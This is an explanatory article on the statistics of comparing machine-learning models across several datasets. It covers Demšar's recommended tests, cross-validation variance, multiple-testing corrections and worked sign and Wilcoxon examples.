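# Comparing Models Across Many Datasets: Demšar's Statistical Tests and Claims of Improvement

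## What does it mean to compare models on several datasets?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples: sorting spam from ordinary email, say, or answering exam questions. People who propose a new model usually want to show that it beats the existing ones. To do so they run all the models on several datasets, each a collection of items with known answers, and compare the scores. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, worked out which statistical tests suit that kind of comparison, and recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two models and the Friedman test, with follow-up tests, for more than two. (A classifier is a model that assigns items to categories.)

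In older studies that compare models across datasets, "model" means a learning algorithm that researchers retrain from scratch on each dataset. In recent work on language models, it means a single system that is trained once and then scored on many test collections, called benchmarks.

### The score table

The results form a score table, with one row per dataset and one column per model. Here is an invented example for two models that classify short texts. Each dataset has 200 test items, and each score is the model's accuracy, the percentage of items it gets right.

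| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.0 | 86.5 | +2.5 |
| News topics | 91.0 | 92.0 | +1.0 |
| Spam | 96.5 | 96.0 | −0.5 |
| Support tickets | 72.0 | 75.5 | +3.5 |
| Medical notes | 65.5 | 67.0 | +1.5 |
| Legal clauses | 78.0 | 80.0 | +2.0 |

B leads on five of six datasets, by 1.7 points on average. These results favor B, but a statistical test is needed to estimate how easily luck alone could produce such a lead.

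On the 200 film reviews, A got 168 right and B got 173. Suppose exactly one of them was right on 25 reviews, B on 15 and A on 10. The null hypothesis is usually that the models perform equally well, in which case each of the 25 disagreements would be a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A fair coin tossed 25 times splits 15 to 10, or more unevenly, 42% of the time, so p = 0.42. Researchers choose a significance level in advance, conventionally 5%, and reject the null hypothesis when p is below it. For that, B would have had to be right on 18 of the 25 (p = 0.043), a lead of 5.5 percentage points.

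A p-value measures how improbable the result would be if the null hypothesis were true. As Demšar points out, it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or Type I error. The significance level caps how often this happens, provided the test's assumptions hold. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a false negative, or Type II error. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose B truly is better and in the long run wins 60% of the reviews on which the two models disagree. With 25 disagreements, that is a true lead of 2.5 points, the same as in the table. The test would still come out significant only about 15% of the time, so a non-significant result does not show that the models are equal.

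### Two questions with two sample sizes

A researcher looking at the table could want to know whether B is better than A at film reviews, or whether B is better than A on datasets of this kind, including ones nobody has tried yet. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separated these questions in a list of nine statistical questions for machine learning, and called the one about new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". A firm that sells a spam filter mainly needs to know which model is better on spam, but somebody who publishes a new learning method generally makes the wider claim, or at least lets readers infer it.

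Dietterich lists four ways chance can affect a comparison on one dataset: which items ended up in the test set, which ended up in the training set, randomness inside the learning algorithm (a neural network starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different network), and wrong labels on some items. The sample size is the number of test items or the number of training runs, depending on which of these sources the statistical test has to account for. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), a study of shortened benchmarks, shows how much the number of items matters. With 10 questions drawn at random from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, one cannot consistently tell apart models whose accuracies on the full benchmark differ by less than 20 points. With 500 questions, the limit drops to 2 points.

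All of this also applies to comparisons across datasets, where the choice of datasets is a further source of chance. Two models can swap places from one dataset to the next, as A and B do on spam, so another sample of datasets might produce a different ranking. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) starts its analysis from this point. The sample size is the number of datasets, which is six in the invented table, although the researcher scored 1,200 items. Demšar remarks that this number can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. According to *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), machine-learning papers typically use as few as three to five datasets, which leaves the tests very little power.

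More items or seeds on the same six datasets cannot substitute for more datasets. Treating them as if they could is called pseudoreplication, which *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately demonstrates. When all 90 paired results in a comparison are treated as independent, the difference is significant. However, many of those pairs are repeated measurements of the same thing, so the count overstates the real sample size about tenfold. With the correct count, the same difference is no longer significant. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give a general rule, which is to count the units that will be new when somebody uses the model. In their simulated set of 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people, the sample size for a claim about new people is 30.

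Papers that test models on many datasets can still answer different questions. One can estimate the probability that B is better on each dataset, then combine the results into a probability that B is better on more than half of them. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) notes that this conclusion applies only to the datasets tested, not to the population they came from.

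### Why the narrower question is the harder one to test

For models that are retrained on each dataset, a comparison on a single dataset needs more delicate statistics than a comparison across several, because of how researchers get the scores.

When a dataset is small, researchers have to use its items more than once. In K-fold cross-validation, they split the dataset into K equal parts, called folds, train the model on all but one, and test it on the remaining fold, repeating this until every fold has been the test set once. Ten folds give ten differences between A and B. A paired t-test, the standard test of whether the average of a set of differences departs from zero, requires the differences to be independent. These ten are not, because any two of the training sets share 80% of the whole dataset, and each fold used for testing in one round is used for training in the other nine.

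Dietterich gives a simple example of how scores from the same dataset can depend on each other. A method labels each item like its nearest neighbour in the training set, and the dataset has a large cluster of items from one class and a small cluster from the other. The dataset is split into two folds, and each fold is used once for training and once for testing. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, the method does badly in both rounds. In one round it has never seen the small class, and in the other it mislabels some items from the large class because their nearest neighbours are in the small cluster. If the small cluster splits evenly, the method does better in both rounds. Because the two scores rise and fall together, they carry less information than two independent scores would.

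Could one measure the dependence and correct for it? Not exactly. Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that for n items in folds of size m the variance of the cross-validation average is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

where σ² is the variance of the error on a single item, ω the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance between errors in different folds. An unbiased estimate built from products of the errors would have to weight the three quantities as the formula does, and those weights add up to 1. But each product also contains the square of the unknown average error, which cancels only if the weights add up to 0. No estimate can satisfy both. In their simulations, ignoring the covariances biased the variance estimate by as much as the variance itself in the difficult cases.

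The remaining option is to approximate, and the approximation in common use comes from Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error*. The ordinary t-test multiplies the variance of the R differences by 1/R, while their version multiplies it by 1/R plus the ratio of test-set size to training-set size. Baygin and colleagues work through a case with 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation, averaging 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 4 points. The ordinary t-test gives p = 0.000055, and the corrected one gives p = 0.091. The added ratio is 1/9 however often the researcher repeats the procedure, so with the same average and standard deviation, even unlimited repetitions would only bring p down to about 0.06. The correction rests on a rough guess at the correlation, as Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge, but in their simulations it kept false positives close to the intended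 rate, while the uncorrected test on repeated random splits far exceeded that rate.

Cross-validation is still a sound way to get an average score, but the uncertainty of that average is hard to judge from the folds. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the variance of the K-fold average does not depend on K, even though the training sets share no items in two-fold cross-validation and most of their items in ten-fold. It also separates the noise due to the random split from the noise due to having this particular sample of data. Repeating cross-validation on one dataset averages away only the noise from the split.

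Demšar's approach uses only each model's average score on each dataset. Demšar asks that this average be reliable, based on enough runs and preferably on the same random splits for every model, but ignores the variance among those runs. The tests instead estimate variance from the differences between datasets, which are independent of one another. Overlapping folds do no harm because they do not bias the average. Versions of the tests that accept several results per model on each dataset require those results to be independent, and Demšar knew of none that could handle overlapping training data. The usual procedure, set out in *Time for a change* (2016), is therefore to average the differences within each dataset and then test the averages.

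The test leaves out the variance of each score, but measurement noise still adds to the scatter of the leads across datasets. Suppose B's true lead varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (the between-dataset spread), and measurement noise adds a standard deviation of 2 points. The leads in the table will then scatter with a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points, and a test on the rows has to work with that scatter. The test doesn't account for which rows are noisier, so a dataset with 50 test items counts as much as one with 50,000. Dietterich criticized tests of this type in 1998 for ignoring the uncertainty of each individual comparison, and the criticism still holds. Ignoring it reduces power but does not produce false positives, as long as the noise favours neither model.

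The overlap problem does not arise for a language model that its developer has trained once, because there are no folds. Counting the disagreements between two finished models, as in the film reviews above, is enough to compare them on one dataset.

### What researchers did in practice

To see how researchers compared models in practice, Demšar reviewed papers from 1999 to 2003 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Of 491 papers, 174 compared at least two models on some performance score. About 42% of these used any statistical procedure to compare the models overall, and the yearly share ranged from 26% in 2002 to 53% in 1999. The 1999 figure is based on only 19 papers, and Demšar warns that many authors did not describe their methods clearly enough to classify with confidence.

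Authors who tested for significance used pairwise t-tests almost exclusively. Some compared just two models, some compared a new model with each of its rivals, and some compared every model with every other. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, yet only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Other authors counted the datasets on which a model won, and between 4% and 16% of papers in a given year counted only the wins that were individually significant. At most 13% of papers in any year used a separate test set, so many of those t-tests presumably ran on overlapping samples.

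That was the state of practice two decades ago, and some conferences now ask authors about it directly. In the checklist that accompanies *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tables that contain text, authors have to state whether their main results come with error bars or significance tests, and which sources of variation these cover. The guidelines give as examples the train/test split, the initialization, the random drawing of a parameter, and the overall run. All of these are sources of chance within a dataset, and the list doesn't include the choice of datasets.

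## Why can testing each dataset separately mislead?

Many papers test each row of the score table on its own, mark the significant wins and count them. A few of the ICML authors in Demšar's survey did this, and Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, describe it as the prominent approach in language processing research. Each test may be sound, but the 5% error rate of a single test does not apply to the count of significant rows.

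### How false positives accumulate

Suppose models A and B perform equally well on 20 datasets, and a researcher runs a valid test on each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore 64%, and the expected number of false positives is one. With 100 datasets, the family-wise error rate reaches 99.4%, as Dror and colleagues calculate, and the expected number of false positives is five.

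A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, so its false positives favour each model equally often. An author who hopes to show that B is better therefore has a 40% chance of at least one spurious win in 20 tests (1 − 0.975²⁰).

The 64% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but the average of one false positive holds even if they aren't. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. Six independent tests would give at least one false positive in 26.5% of experiments, but the simulation gave 19.2%. Tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together, so the same number of false positives is spread over fewer experiments.

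Readers can allow for this only if they know how many tests the researcher ran. Suppose a paper reports significant differences on three datasets. If the researcher tested only those three, luck is a poor explanation, because three tests all give false positives only once in 8,000 times. With 20 tests, three or more false positives occur about 7.5% of the time. The published results look the same in both cases. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison it performs, including those it does not highlight.

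### Reading too much into the significant rows

A significant gain on one dataset and a non-significant gain on another don't show that a model helped more on the first. Yet even when a table shows every result, readers tend to conclude that B is especially good at film reviews because its gain was significant there but not on news. Gelman and Stern (2006) pointed out this error in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, and Born (2019), in *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, turns their numbers into a classroom example about two drugs that help sick mice stay on a rotating rod. One drug adds 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10 (the standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance) and p = 0.012. The other adds 10 seconds, also with a standard error of 10, and p = 0.32. The difference between the drugs is 15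 seconds, with a standard error of 14 and p = 0.29, so these numbers don't establish that one drug works better than the other.

Differences in dataset size make this worse. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes two trials that both observe a gain of exactly 3. The standard error is 2 in one trial and 1 in the other, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, although the results agree perfectly. Similarly, the same gain from B can be significant on a benchmark with 10,000 questions and non-significant on one with 500. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that even two runs of an identical experiment could easily give p = 0.2 and p = 0.005, since the two estimates would be only about 1.1 standard errors of their difference apart. A claim that B gains more on one dataset than on another requires a test of the difference between the two gains.

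Significant gains also overstate the true gain on average. On the film reviews, B needed an observed lead of at least 5.5 points to reach significance. If B's true lead is 2.5 points, the average significant win is 6.25 points, and every significant win overstates the true lead by a factor of at least 2.2. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to Dayal and Kalia in *Statistical or Actual Significance?*, wrote that with small samples and small effects, significant findings will almost certainly overstate the effect. The bias shrinks as power grows, because a test that detects nearly every real gain filters out very few of the lower estimates. Averaging over all the rows, rather than only the significant ones, avoids this bias.

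Some researchers defend counting only significant wins because the other wins may be random. Demšar responds with a thought experiment in which model A beats model B on all of 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly. Counting only significant wins would credit neither model with a win, even though A is very unlikely to have won 1,000 times by chance. Demšar concludes that the practice makes comparisons less reliable, since it uses an arbitrary threshold of p = 0.05 to decide which wins count.

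### What the corrections guarantee

Statisticians have standard ways to limit false positives across many tests. In an invented comparison on five datasets, B is ahead on all of them, with p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05, so the naive count of significant differences is four.

With five tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/5 = 0.01, and two rows pass. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less because the chance of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of the five tests' individual chances, each at most 1%. This holds however the tests depend on one another.

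Holm's method gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/5, 0.05/4, 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Here 0.001 is below 0.01, and 0.01 is below 0.0125, but 0.02 is above 0.0167, so two rows survive again. If the second p-value had been 0.012, it would have survived Holm's method but not Bonferroni's. The guarantee still holds with the relaxed thresholds. Suppose that m of the null hypotheses are true. When the method reaches the first of these, it has rejected only false ones, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of m true null hypotheses gets a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's method needs no extra assumptions and rejects everything that Bonferroni's does, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that it is easier to explain.

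A researcher can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With N tests, the researcher finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/N, and declares that result and all smaller p-values significant. In the example the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and four rows are significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. It is an average over the whole list, so a researcher with 60 significant rows should expect up to three of them to be false positives, with no indication of which three. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the procedure for exploratory analysis, where it is important not to miss real effects.

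Demšar considered the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing models, because the researcher must decide what rate is acceptable. That objection is weak, since controlling the family-wise error rate also requires choosing an acceptable rate. Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's method for identifying the datasets where one model is better, but consider the false discovery rate useful when there are many datasets and a few errors are tolerable. I think the choice should depend on how the results will be used, and a researcher who will cite results on individual datasets needs to control the family-wise error rate.

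A correction also depends on which tests the researcher groups together. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) examines whether asking a chatbot for one style, such as a professional tone, changes another, such as friendliness. It uses 2,496 tests in 16 groups of 156 and corrects each group separately. One result has p = 0.0025, which looks convincing alone, but multiplying it by the 156 tests in its group gives 0.39. Without correction, 1,798 tests are significant. Holm's method leaves 1,400 and Bonferroni's leaves 1,347. If the tests are valid, chance should produce at most about 125 false positives among the 2,496 tests, so most of the 398 results that Holm's method removed were probably real. Corrections make the remaining significant results more trustworthy, but they can't recover real effects that the separate tests missed.

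### On how many datasets is one model really better?

Dror and colleagues separate two questions that the naive count combines, namely on how many datasets B is really better than A, and which datasets those are. They use Holm's method to identify the datasets. To estimate the number, they adapt partial conjunction testing, a method that the statisticians Benjamini and Heller published in 2008.

Let N be the number of datasets and k the unknown number on which B is truly better. For each u from 1 to N, the null hypothesis is that k is smaller than u. If so, B is truly better on at most u − 1 datasets. In the worst case, those datasets supply the u − 1 smallest p-values, and the remaining N − u + 1 all come from datasets with no real gain. So the researcher drops the u − 1 smallest p-values, as Wang and Owen (2015) explain in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, and applies an ordinary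 combined test to the rest. If the remaining p-values are unlikely to arise by chance alone, the researcher concludes that B is better on at least u datasets.

Dror and colleagues use two ways to combine the remaining p-values. Writing p(i) for the i-th smallest, the Bonferroni form is

(N − u + 1) × p(u)

and the Fisher form is

P( χ² with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom ≥ −2 × [ln p(u) + … + ln p(N)] )

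The Bonferroni form depends only on the smallest remaining p-value, while the Fisher form depends on the product of all the remaining p-values, so several moderately small ones can together provide strong evidence. The results for the invented example are as follows.

| Claim | Smallest p-value left | Bonferroni form | Fisher form |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better on at least 1 dataset | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
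| At least 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| At least 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| At least 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.037 |
| All 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The researcher moves down the table until a value exceeds 0.05. The count is 2 with the Bonferroni-based method and 4 with the Fisher-based method. Each count is a lower bound on k, with at most a 5% chance of being too high. Trying several values of u does not raise this chance, because a count can be too high only if the test rejects the true statement that k is smaller than k + 1, and a valid test does that at most 5% of the time.

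The naive count is also 4, but it has no such guarantee. The Fisher-based count doesn't identify the four datasets, and picking those with the four smallest p-values could be wrong more than 5% of the time. The Bonferroni-based count always equals the number of datasets that Holm's method identifies, so Holm's method provides a list that matches the count.

The Fisher form requires independent datasets. Five independent datasets with p = 0.10 each combine to p = 0.01, because together they provide stronger evidence than any one alone. If the five were copies of one dataset, the formula would still give 0.01, even though the combined evidence should give only p = 0.10. Dror and colleagues treat two datasets as independent if they share no items and neither is a transformation of the other.

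They checked the guarantees in 1,000 simulations, each using p-values for 100 datasets with no real difference. With independent datasets, the naive count was too high in 96.3% of runs, the Fisher-based count in 2.1% and the Bonferroni-based count in 0.1%. These rates are all lower than exact calculation gives (99.4%, 5% and 4.9%), so the simulated p-values probably didn't quite match the description, but the naive count was still too high far more often than the other two. When 66 of the 100 tests were correlated, the Fisher-based count was too high in 23.4% of runs and the Bonferroni-based count in 4.6%.

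Dror and colleagues then reanalysed published comparisons on four language tasks, using the 5% level:

| Task and models | Datasets | Independent? | Naive count | Bonferroni-based | Fisher-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing grammar: Mate against SpaCy | 7 | Yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing grammar: Mate against Redshift | 7 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Tagging parts of speech: MIMICK against CHAR→TAG | 23 | Yes | 11 | 6 | 16 |
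| Classifying reviews: AE-SCL-SR against MSDA | 12 | No | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Word similarity: word2vec against GloVe | 12 | No | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Mate and Redshift are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, and the datasets are seven genres of English text. Mate leads in every genre, by 0.4 to 1.0 points, but only two of the leads are significant on their own. Dropping the four smallest p-values leaves 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. None of these is significant alone, but Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.045, which raises the count of genres where Mate is better to 5. The naive count of 2 understates the evidence here.

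The naive count overstates the evidence for the review classifiers. The 12 datasets are pairs of product categories, one for training and one for testing, and they share only four distinct test sets. An odd batch of test reviews would affect three results at once, so only the Bonferroni form is valid here. It supports a claim about 6 datasets, compared with the naive count of 10. At the 1% level, it supports a claim about only 2.

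The tagging result has a problem that Dror and colleagues do not mention. Their null hypothesis is "the new model is no better", which calls for a one-sided p-value, but the p-values for the 23 languages are small whenever the taggers differ, whichever one is ahead. MIMICK leads in only 13 languages, so a finding that it is better in at least 16 cannot be right. Of the 11 significant differences, seven favour CHAR→TAG. Dror and colleagues list the six languages picked out by Holm's method as wins for MIMICK, but CHAR→TAG has the higher accuracy in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). In the word-similarity task, one of the six datasets likewise favours GloVe. The counts for both tasks are therefore counts of datasets on which the models differ in either direction. The method is still valid, but it needs one-sided p-values.

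According to Dror and colleagues, Demšar's tests establish whether there is an effect on at least one dataset. That description fits the case u = 1 better than it fits Demšar's tests, which weigh all the gains and losses together. If B were better than A on one dataset and worse on 19, B would be better on at least one dataset, but a test in Demšar's style would favour A. Dror and colleagues' method suits a collection of distinct languages or domains where the reader wants to know how widely a gain holds. Its results apply only to the datasets in the collection.

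### Intervals in 25 settings

Separate testing is still common in evaluations of language models. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 language models write unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. The benchmark has 3,642 functions from real projects in five programming languages. The models worked with five kinds of context, such as the function alone or the whole file around it, which makes 25 combinations of language and context.

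Le Quang and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate of the top three models in each setting. Such intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, if the assumptions hold. They used the bootstrap, redrawing the results at random, with repetition, 10,000 times and recording how much the pass rate varied. In 10 of the 25 settings, the top model's interval lay entirely above the runner-up's. Le Quang and colleagues write that these settings are mainly in PHP, Julia and Go, but in their published pass rates and intervals, five are in PHP, three in Julia and two in Ruby.

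Requiring non-overlapping 95% intervals is much stricter than using a 5% test. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, a 5% test needs a gap of 2.77 standard errors (1.96 × √2), while the intervals separate only at 3.92 (1.96 × 2), which corresponds to p = 0.006. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for two samples from identical populations failed to overlap only about 0.5% of the time, and it took 84% intervals to approximate a 5% test. At a rate of 0.6% per setting, about one in seven studies with 25 settings would produce a false separation, so luck is unlikely to explain the 10 separations.

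Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the other 15 settings are not necessarily ties. Separate intervals also ignore the pairing when both models attempt the same functions. In Rust with file context, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 21.2% (interval 18.6 to 23.8) and GPT-5.2 passed 17.9% (15.5 to 20.4). These intervals overlap, but a paired test on the functions that only one model passed gives p = 0.0013.

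Le Quang and colleagues ran 90 such paired tests and report 56 as significant after Holm's correction. However, the p-values in their table are what the test statistics give without correction. If all 90 tests form one family, the threshold for the 56th smallest p-value is 0.05/35 = 0.0014. Four of the listed results, with p-values from 0.0024 to 0.0119, would then fail it.

Each language's five settings reuse the same functions, so the 25 settings are not independent datasets. For a claim about programming languages in general, the sample size is five.

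## How do you test whether one model beats another across datasets?

A test across datasets takes the difference between two models' scores on each dataset and measures how easily chance could have produced those differences. Demšar considered four methods, which were comparing the models' average scores, the paired t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They differ mainly in how much information they use from each difference. Comparing averages and the t-test use its full size, the Wilcoxon test uses its direction and its rank by size, and the sign test uses only its direction. All the tests assume that the datasets are independent.

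### An example with 14 datasets

Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an item until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The setting m is the minimum number of training examples in a leaf. The plain version uses m = 0. For the tuned version, cross-validation within the training data selects m from nine values between 0 and 50. Both versions are scored by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

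| Dataset | Plain C4.5 | Tuned C4.5 | Lead of tuned | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 |
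| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 |
| Contraceptive method choice | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheumatism | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 |

The last column, which only the Wilcoxon test needs, ranks the leads from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Leads of equal size each get the average of their ranks.

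### Comparing averages

The plain version averages 0.805 over the 14 datasets and the tuned version 0.820. These averages make sense only if a gain of 0.01 means the same thing on every dataset, and it often doesn't. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 removes half of the remaining mistakes, while going from 0.60 to 0.61 removes one in forty. Demšar calls averages over such different datasets meaningless. The exception is a set of closely related problems, such as records of one disease from several hospitals.

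Two averages also say nothing about chance, so a researcher might try an ordinary t-test for two separate groups, which divides the gap between the averages by its standard error:

t = (average of B − average of A) / √(s_A²/N + s_B²/N)

Here N is the number of datasets, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each model's scores. Both are about 0.16 because some datasets are far harder than others. The result is t = 0.26 and p = 0.80, which is no evidence that one model is better. The test treats differences in difficulty between datasets as noise, even though both models were evaluated on the same datasets.

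### The paired t-test

The paired t-test removes that noise by working on the leads. With d̄ for the average lead and s for the standard deviation of the leads,

t = d̄ / (s/√N)

The average lead is 0.0155, and the standard deviation of the leads is 0.0204, an eighth of the spread of the scores. So t = 0.0155 / (0.0204/√14) = 2.85. With 14 datasets, the t distribution has 13 degrees of freedom, and the critical value for a two-tailed test at the 5% level is 2.16. The lead is therefore significant, with a p-value of 0.014.

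The paired t-test averages the leads, so they still need to be comparable across datasets. One remedy is to divide each lead by the mean of the two scores on that dataset. On the tree example, this gives t = 2.65 and p = 0.020, which is close to the result without the division. Dividing corrects for datasets where all scores are low, but a relative gain of 2% may still matter more on one dataset than on another.

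With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test also requires the leads to be normally distributed, according to Demšar. Researchers can hardly check this, because normality tests rarely detect departures from normality in samples that small.

The t-test requires the average lead to be close to normally distributed, but some researchers overstate this requirement. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found five that apply it to the raw scores. Averages approach normality as the sample grows, whatever the shape of the data. In the tree example, the scores need not be normal, but with only 14 datasets the leads should be roughly normal.

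### The sign test

The sign test counts wins. If the two models are equally good, each should win about half the datasets, like a fair coin. The two-tailed p-value for w wins out of N, with w above half, is

p = 2 × [C(N, w) + C(N, w + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

where C(N, w) is the number of ways to choose w datasets from N. The test needs neither comparable scores nor normality. It ignores size completely, so a lead of 0.005 counts as much as one of 0.063.

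The tuned tree won on ten datasets, lost on two and tied on two. Demšar splits ties evenly because they support the null hypothesis, which gives the tree 11 wins out of 14. The critical value for 14 datasets in the published table is also 11, so Demšar reports a significant difference with p < 0.05.

An exact calculation gives a different result. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible outcomes, 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470 have 11 or more wins, a probability of 0.029 one-tailed and 0.057 two-tailed. Eleven wins is therefore not significant in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, which requires 12.

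The table wrongly labels its values as two-tailed. The 5% row matches a one-tailed test for every number of datasets from 5 to 25 except 23 and 24, and for ten of these 21 sample sizes, the printed number of wins is too small for a two-tailed test. With five datasets, for example, the table requires five wins, but that gives a two-tailed p of 0.0625. The rule for larger samples, N/2 + 1.96 × √N/2, doesn't reveal the error either. For 14 datasets it gives 10.7, which also rounds up to 11, because the normal approximation is too rough at this size. A researcher who decided beforehand to look only for an improvement could defend using the values for a one-tailed test, but the table doesn't present them that way.

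The result also depends on how you handle ties. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, drop them, which is the more common practice. In the tree example, that leaves ten wins out of 12 and p = 0.039, which is significant. They also count leads of 0.01 or less as ties, which would leave six wins and no losses, with p = 0.031. Three reasonable ways of handling small leads give p-values of 0.057, 0.039 and 0.031, so it makes little sense to treat 0.05 as a sharp cutoff.

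### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test uses more information than the sign test, which counts only how many datasets each model wins, and less than the t-test, which uses the actual size of each difference. It ranks the differences by size, so a large lead counts for more than a small one, but only because its rank is higher.

1. Compute the lead on each dataset.
2. Rank the leads by size, ignoring the sign, with 1 for the smallest.
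3. Add up the ranks of the datasets where B leads (R⁺) and of those where A leads (R⁻). Split the ranks of zero leads evenly between the two sums, leaving one out if their number is odd.
4. Compare the smaller sum, T, with a critical value.

The tuned tree lost on breast cancer (rank 7) and iris (rank 3.5), and half the ranks of the two ties add 1.5, so R⁻ = 12. The other ranks add up to R⁺ = 93. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so it is significant here.

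The critical value comes from counting. If the models are equally good, each rank is as likely to land in one sum as in the other, so all 16,384 ways of dividing the ranks 1 to 14 are equally likely. In 70 of them R⁻ is 12 or less, and in another 70 R⁺ is. The p-value is therefore 140/16,384, or 0.009. Here the treatment of ties matters little, since dropping the two zero leads gives 0.007. Beyond about 25 datasets, where the printed tables stop, researchers use an approximation:

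z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is below −1.96.

Rank sums are hard to interpret directly, but the formula in *Time for a change* implies an equivalent description. The 14 datasets form 105 pairs, including each dataset paired with itself. If we add the tuned tree's leads on the two datasets in each pair, the total is positive for 93 pairs, counting a total of zero as half. The Wilcoxon test thus measures how consistently one model leads across pairs of datasets.

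The Wilcoxon test's main assumption is that, under the null hypothesis, one model's leads over the other are spread symmetrically around zero. Suppose model B trails model A by one point on 80% of all datasets and leads by four points on the other 20%. B's average lead is zero, but its leads on two randomly chosen datasets add up to a positive number only 36% of the time, so with enough datasets the test will declare A better. This is a false positive for someone who cares about the average, though A is the better choice for someone who wants the model that wins on a typical dataset.

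*Time for a Change*, a tutorial Demšar co-wrote, states that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is miscalibrated when the differences between the two models' scores are not distributed symmetrically. Strictly, researchers should test for symmetry first, but a non-significant result would not prove symmetry, and the extra test would require another correction for multiple testing. Researchers usually skip the check, and so does the tutorial, but its Bayesian version of the test does not assume symmetry.

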